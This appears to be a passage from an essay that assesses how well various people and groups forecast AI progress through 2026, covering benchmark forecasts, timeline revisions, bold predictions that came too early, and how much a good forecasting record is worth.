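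Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that experts did better, and that company leaders were a little too optimistic. Advances that leaders expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months. If the same ratio held over longer periods, which nobody has been able to test, advances they expected within two years would take two to six years.

His comparison is limited because he picked the forecasts himself and only five of his own were formal. Three of those were within the range he had given, and two, in mathematics and programming, missed badly. The two misses probably have the same cause, since developers trained models heavily on both subjects, so they are closer to one surprise than two.

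*AI 2027* did well for a scenario that most readers found extreme. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the story. At that pace, events that the story places at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. However, the scenario's creators were grading their own work, and they could grade only the part before AI takes over AI research. By November, the AI Futures Project thought that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the story, a result it called "very unexpected".

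In April, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August his median was November 2027. Two revisions in a row toward earlier dates suggest that he was adjusting too slowly, because a forecaster who can guess the direction of the next revision should make it now. Lifland's August forecast will be harder to prove wrong, because he gave the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070.

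Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to adjust after a surprise. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly 12 hours. Each of the suite's 19 longest software tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her January numbers "much too conservative" and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours.

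METR's November results suggest a horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week. That is 0.7 doublings above her first forecast, from January, and 1.3 below her second, so the first now looks closer. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then and the year isn't over. It is still a reason not to shorten a forecast too far after one impressive model, particularly when the measurement behind the change was so uncertain.

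Some forecasts are hard to score. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a mid-year review of one person's predictions, found that several AI systems had got perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, which settled one prediction. Another was that AI would write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. AI had found new proofs by then, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper alone, so the forecaster couldn't say whether the prediction had come true.

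### Predictions that came too early

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would interpret medical scans better than they do within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and hospitals are short of them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this forecast as a miss.

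Headcount tests Hinton's advice, which would have made the shortage worse, but it doesn't directly test whether software reads scans better than doctors do. Hinton predicted what would happen to a job from how well AI would do on a test, and overlooked radiologists' other work and how long hospitals take to change. Anyone who predicts mass unemployment from a benchmark score is reasoning the same way.

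Elon Musk overestimated how capable AI would be by the end of 2025. In December 2024, he wrote that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by then, but at the end of 2025 models still couldn't count objects in a picture as reliably as a child. AI Forecast Ledger also records misses for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected AI to be writing 90% of code by then, and for OpenAI's Sam Altman, who expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025. It had settled five predictions by September 2026, and only the prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025 had come true.

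That is a poor record for bold predictions, but it covers only five, and the site picks the loudest ones. Two of the four misses also depend on how the prediction is interpreted. For example, agents were doing useful work for programmers by late 2025, but whether that counts as joining the workforce is a matter of opinion.

Most forecasters were right that AI would have had little visible effect on economic output or employment by now. They could be right about this even if they underestimated AI companies' revenue, because the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July is only about 0.3% of US output. LEAP's median expert expects white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if past trends continued. That effect would be noticeable, but far smaller than the 10% to 20% unemployment that Amodei has said is possible within five years.

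### What a good record is worth

Checking forecasts this early is more likely to reveal those that were too late than those that were too early. If someone predicts a breakthrough in 2050 and it is really coming in 2090, nobody can show the error until 2050. Suppose forecasters give each of twenty milestones an even chance of arriving by 2050, the odds are right, and two have happened by 2026. Anyone who scores only those two will find the forecasts decades too late, even though the full set was sound.

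The 2054 date for a famous mathematical problem could partly be an example of this, but AI has since solved too many open problems for luck to explain it. Bold predictions with near dates have the opposite problem. They come due first, so a list of settled predictions by AI's loudest enthusiasts soon includes many failures.

Forecasts of a number on a fixed date are a fairer test, because they can be checked whether progress is fast or slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that collected such forecasts from 421 people. They were mostly early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 41%. They were almost exactly right on a test of machine-learning research, too high on software repair (88% forecast, 81% actual) and too low on computer use (60% forecast,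 73% actual) and cybersecurity (62% forecast, 82% actual). They also expected three AI companies to have combined revenue of $16 billion, but the total was $30.4 billion.

People who already expected fast progress were about right on benchmarks over a single year, while the panels of experts and superforecasters expected too little. This may partly reflect who chose to answer, since the survey recruited mostly through a newsletter about AI. Some forecasters also saw new scores from OpenAI's o3 before they answered, which made the questions easier.

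But forecasters' accuracy on benchmarks gave little indication of when human-level AI would arrive. In that survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Lifland and Erdil, for example, can expect similar scores next year and still disagree by a decade or more about when full automation will arrive, because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a weaker guide to what remains than Lifland does.

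The 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion. On the 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Neither group did better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their view of the long-term risks to humanity.

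A correct forecast is evidence for one view over another only if the other view made the result less likely. Experts gave Olympiad gold an 8.6% chance and superforecasters gave it 2.3%, a ratio of 3.7 to 1. On that question alone, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now favour the experts by 79% to 21%. If both groups had said 8%, the result would be no reason to trust one over the other. Most benchmark questions provide little evidence for choosing between the views of people who expect AGI in 2030 and those who expect it in 2045, since both can expect next year's scores to rise.

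Over the past two years, anyone forecasting AI's scores in mathematics or programming would have done better to extend the recent trend than to assume it was about to slow. But a forecast about all human tasks also requires predicting how AI will improve at work that no benchmark measures well, and nobody yet has a record of doing that. The 2022 tournament will offer a small test in 2030, because it asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.
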